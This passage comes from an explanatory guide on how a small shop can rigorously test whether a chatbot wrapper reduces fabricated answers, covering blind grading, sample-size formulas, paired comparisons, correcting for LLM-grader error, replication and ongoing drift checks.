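The shop also has to decide what counts as declining. Khoeurn and colleagues sorted responses into clean refusals, hedges that admit a gap but then offer related information, and answers. On the ten unanswerable questions, MARO never refused cleanly and hedged on seven to nine, depending on the run. Plain retrieval refused all ten, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. The shop should count "I couldn't find our policy, but refunds usually take 14 days" as an answer, because it gives the customer a figure. The report should also state how many questions the system refused that the help pages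 do answer, since employees will have to handle those.

### Grading without knowing which system answered

Blind grading may matter for automatic graders as well as human ones. Khoeurn and colleagues had an automatic grader mark the same 100 answers from MARO twice, once with the record of MARO's own checking step and once without it. Ninety-five answers got the same correctness score both times, and the other five all scored higher with the record. Five differences would all go the same way by chance one time in 16, so this is weak evidence, but hiding the record from the grader takes almost no effort.

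The shop copies all the answers into plain text, removes source links and phrases such as "I have checked our help pages", gives each answer a random number, and shuffles the answers. A program can test the links separately. Employees who know the shop's policies then grade the answers against its records. Two of them independently grade the same sample so the shop can see how often they disagree. The shop does not use the supplier's checker for grading.

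### How many questions the comparison needs

A comparison can go wrong by reporting a difference that is due to chance or by missing a real one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of the first error and a 20% risk of the second. They describe the latter as 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. If two systems fabricate at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed from each is roughly

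*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 20% risk. For a fall from 10% to 1%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 97,

or about 100 answers per system. The formula is slightly optimistic when errors are this rare. With Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the approximation, 100 answers give a power of about 76%, so 120 would be safer.

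Beating the bare model that declines equally often is harder. Detecting a fall from 5.5% to 1% takes about 240 answers per system. Each system answers 80% of the questions, so the shop plans for 300 questions.

The shop makes four comparisons, and any of them could succeed by chance. If the claim is that the wrapper beats all four alternatives, each comparison can keep the 5% threshold, because the claim fails if any one comparison fails. But if the shop wants to announce whichever comparisons succeed, it needs a correction such as Holm's, which requires that chance would produce the most convincing result less than 1.25% of the time and relaxes the threshold step by step for the others.

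### Using the same questions for every system

The formula above assumes that each system gets its own questions. If the systems all answer the same questions, the shop can compare them question by question, which Miller recommends wherever practical. Some questions are hard for every system, and pairing the answers removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as fabrication, only the questions on which the two systems differ help show which is better. Suppose both systems answer the same 100 questions. On nine of them only the bare model fabricates, and on one only the wrapped system does. If the wrapper made no difference, each of those ten questions would be equally likely to favor either system, like a coin toss. Ten tosses split 9–1 or more unevenly about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By the same calculation, splits of 6–0,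 8–1 and 10–2 also fall below 5%.

Let *b* be the share of questions on which only the bare model fabricates, and *c* the share on which only the wrapped system does. The number of questions needed becomes

*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] ÷ (*b* − *c*)².

If *b* is 9.5% and *c* is 0.5%, the difference is again nine points, and *n* is 89 instead of 97. The reduction is small because the wrapped system makes few errors, so the two systems can't share many. Pairing helps much more when the improvement is modest. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% would take about 1,350 questions per system without pairing, but only about 430 with pairing if both systems fabricate on the same 6% of questions, so that *b* is 4% and *c* is 1%.

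A model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. MARO's lead over plain retrieval on all 100 questions was 0.150 in the first run, zero in the second and 0.030 in the third. A team that stopped after the first run would have published the largest of the three leads. The shop can ask every question several times and average the scores into one observation per question. In Miller's worked example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the result by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Adding new questions can reduce the variance beyond that limit.

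### Questions that share a source

Ten questions about one confusing help page provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Kohli's formula for panels of judges can be adapted to estimate how many independent questions a set is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*],

where *m* is the number of questions per source and *r* is the correlation between results from the same source. If the shop's 300 questions came from 30 help pages, ten per page, and the correlation was 0.2, they would be worth only about 107. That might be enough to detect a fall from 10% to 1%, but not one from 5.5%.

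This adjustment can be large in real tests. Miller recalculated the standard error, a measure of a score's uncertainty, for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages roughly tripled it, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The shop should take only one question from each customer's conversation and spread the sample over as many topics as it can. It should also record the relevant page for each question, because the analysis has to treat pages as the independent units.

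### Supporting a stated rate

The 300 questions can show that the wrapped system fabricates less often than the alternatives, but not that it fabricates in at most 1% of answers. If it fabricated in one of 100 answers, the true rate could still be above 5%.

By the zero-failure bound, 300 answers without a fabrication would support a claim of "below 1%". But a wrapper with a true fabrication rate of 0.5% would produce 300 such answers only 22% of the time. For that wrapper to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 2,000 answers and a rule that allows up to 12 fabrications. The shop could run all the systems on 300 questions and then only the wrapped system on another 2,200. A wrapper whose true rate is exactly 1% will usually fail this test at any sample size, so a careful supplier advertises a limit well above the rate it expects.

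By the same bound, "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 clean answers, and no number supports "never".

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so the shop may want a language model to grade most of them. Two numbers describe such a grader. Sensitivity is the share of fabrications that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both from answers that people have also graded, and then applying a correction from 1978. For a rate of fabrication, the correction is

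true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that the grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 3% of the answers. Then

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.5%.

Of 1,000 answers, 15 contain a fabrication, and the grader flags about 10 of those. It also flags 2% of the 985 clean answers, or about 20. So two-thirds of its roughly 30 flags are false alarms.

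The corrected figure is fragile when fabrications are rare. The same 3% would imply no fabrications if the specificity were 97%, and a fabrication rate of 2.9% if the specificity were 99%. Even if people had graded 800 clean answers and 200 fabricated ones to measure the grader, and the grader had marked 1,000 test answers, the 95% interval around the 1.5% would run from zero to nearly 4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this uncertainty properly. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 pairs. Its intervals allow for error in both estimates and treat the 82 reviewed papers, not the 65,704 pairs, as the independent units.

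*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a failure rate is below a stated limit when the grader is imperfect. Applying it to the shop's 1% limit shows how hard it is to support a claim that errors are rare. The grader would flag 2.68% of answers from a system exactly at the limit. Suppose the shop has 3,000 automatically graded answers and has measured the grader on 400 clean answers and 100 fabrications. After allowing for uncertainty, the system passes only if the grader flags less than about 1.4% of its answers. But this grader flags 2% of clean answers, so even a wrapper that never fabricated would almost always fail.

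For a claim this strict, people should read all the answers, or at least every answer that the grader flags. Reading only the flagged answers has the same weakness as Pieces' procedure. If the grader flags only 70% of the bad answers, the shop would need about 430 clean answers, instead of 300, to support "below 1%".

The correction can also mislead when a grader's accuracy differs between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well automatic graders told two small models' right answers from their wrong ones, using sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

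Wrappers are especially likely to cause this problem because the fabrications left in a wrapped system's answers have already got past one checker, so they may be harder for a grader to recognise. If the grader's sensitivity fell to 40% for those answers, an observed rate of 3% would mean a true rate of 2.6%, not 1.5%. People therefore need to grade a sample from each system. The choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring these two sources of uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

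### What a replication needs

To repeat the trial, an outsider needs access to the same version of the wrapped system under terms that allow systematic testing, which LexisNexis's terms did not. The outsider also needs the prompts and settings for the comparison systems, the test questions with the relevant records, and the complete logs. The logs should include the answers and the graders' decisions, so that someone who disagrees with the definition of a fabrication can recount the fabrications without rerunning the systems.

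The right to publish must not depend on the result, though it did in the Vals AI study. The shop can publish half of the questions and give the rest to an independent tester, so that later tests still have unseen questions. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, August 2026) describes a government version of this arrangement, in which NIST tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. The program starts with image analysis, so it doesn't yet help a shop with a chatbot. A replication is more informative if the independent tester also draws new questions, since repeating the old ones can't show whether the first sample was unusually easy.

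### When to test again

The result applies to the system the shop froze. The shop needs a new test if it changes the model, the prompt or the checker, or if the help pages or customers' questions change significantly.

Providers can also change how they serve a model without telling customers. To catch this, the shop can run 100 new everyday questions each week and investigate if four or more answers contain a fabrication. At a true fabrication rate of 1%, this rule would trigger a needless investigation in about 2% of weeks. It would almost certainly catch a return to 10%, but would have only a 14% chance of catching a rise to 2% in any one week.

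To show that a planned update hasn't made the system worse, the shop should decide beforehand how large a rise it could tolerate, then check that the whole interval for the change lies below that limit. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a very small test would nearly always produce one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also adds a useful check by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, where any reported difference comes from a fault in the method.

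### The least evidence for each claim

The numbers assume independent questions that the builders haven't seen, and graders who miss nothing.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| "It can admit that it doesn't know" | One complete transcript |
| "It fabricates less than the bare model" | About 100 answers per system if the rate falls from 10% to 1%, or about 430 paired questions if it falls from 10% to 7%, with blind grading and equal coverage |
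| "The wrapper's design is what helps" | The same, with a win over all four comparison systems (about 240 answers each in the shop's case) |
| "It resists misleading questions" | A separate adversarial set, with the testers' effort and every attempt on record |
| "Below 1%" | 300 everyday answers without a fabrication, or about 2,000 with at most 12 |
| "Below 0.1%" | About 3,000 everyday answers without a fabrication |
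| "It never fabricates" | No number of answers; an argument that covers every possible output, as a proof kernel provides |

### A version for one day

Someone building a wrapper alone may object that only large companies have the resources for this. Reading 3,000 answers at 90 seconds each takes one person 75 hours, and a small builder may have a better product than a competitor with a testing department. The objection has some force, and the official guidance doesn't fully answer it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* suggests that automated benchmarks may suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but a public benchmark doesn't include the questions the bicycle shop's customers ask. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which steps a tester with few resources should put first.

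But the cost of a test depends mostly on how strong the claim is, and a builder can choose a weaker one. Large companies run small tests too. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) used 29 labelled cases to test the guardrail of an email-handling system at the software company EPAM. Even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. The researchers don't claim reliability in production, and they write that a reported improvement needs a control and repeated measurement, which is a reasonable standard for a small builder too.

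A builder who has only one day should drop the stated rate and just compare the wrapped model with the same model given one cautionary sentence, because a wrapper that can't beat that sentence isn't worth using. In the first hour, the builder freezes the wrapper, defines what counts as a fabrication and posts the plan online. A colleague supplies 100 recent customer emails, on varied topics, that the builder has never used. Both systems answer them in the same session, in alternating order, and a program shuffles the 200 answers.

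The colleague then grades them against the company's documents, which takes about five hours at 90 seconds each. The builder counts the emails on which only one system fabricated and looks for a split of at least 6–0, 8–1 or 10–2. For a more careful analysis, *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone Python library that calculates sample sizes and adjusts for related questions and multiple comparisons. If the wrapped system declined many more emails than the other, the builder can't yet tell whether the wrapped system answers better or just less often, and should report this.

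The builder then publishes the emails, with personal details removed, and all 200 answers, along with a statement such as "On 100 customer emails from November, the wrapped system fabricated in 2 answers and declined to answer 12. The same model with one sentence of caution fabricated in 11 and declined to answer 10."
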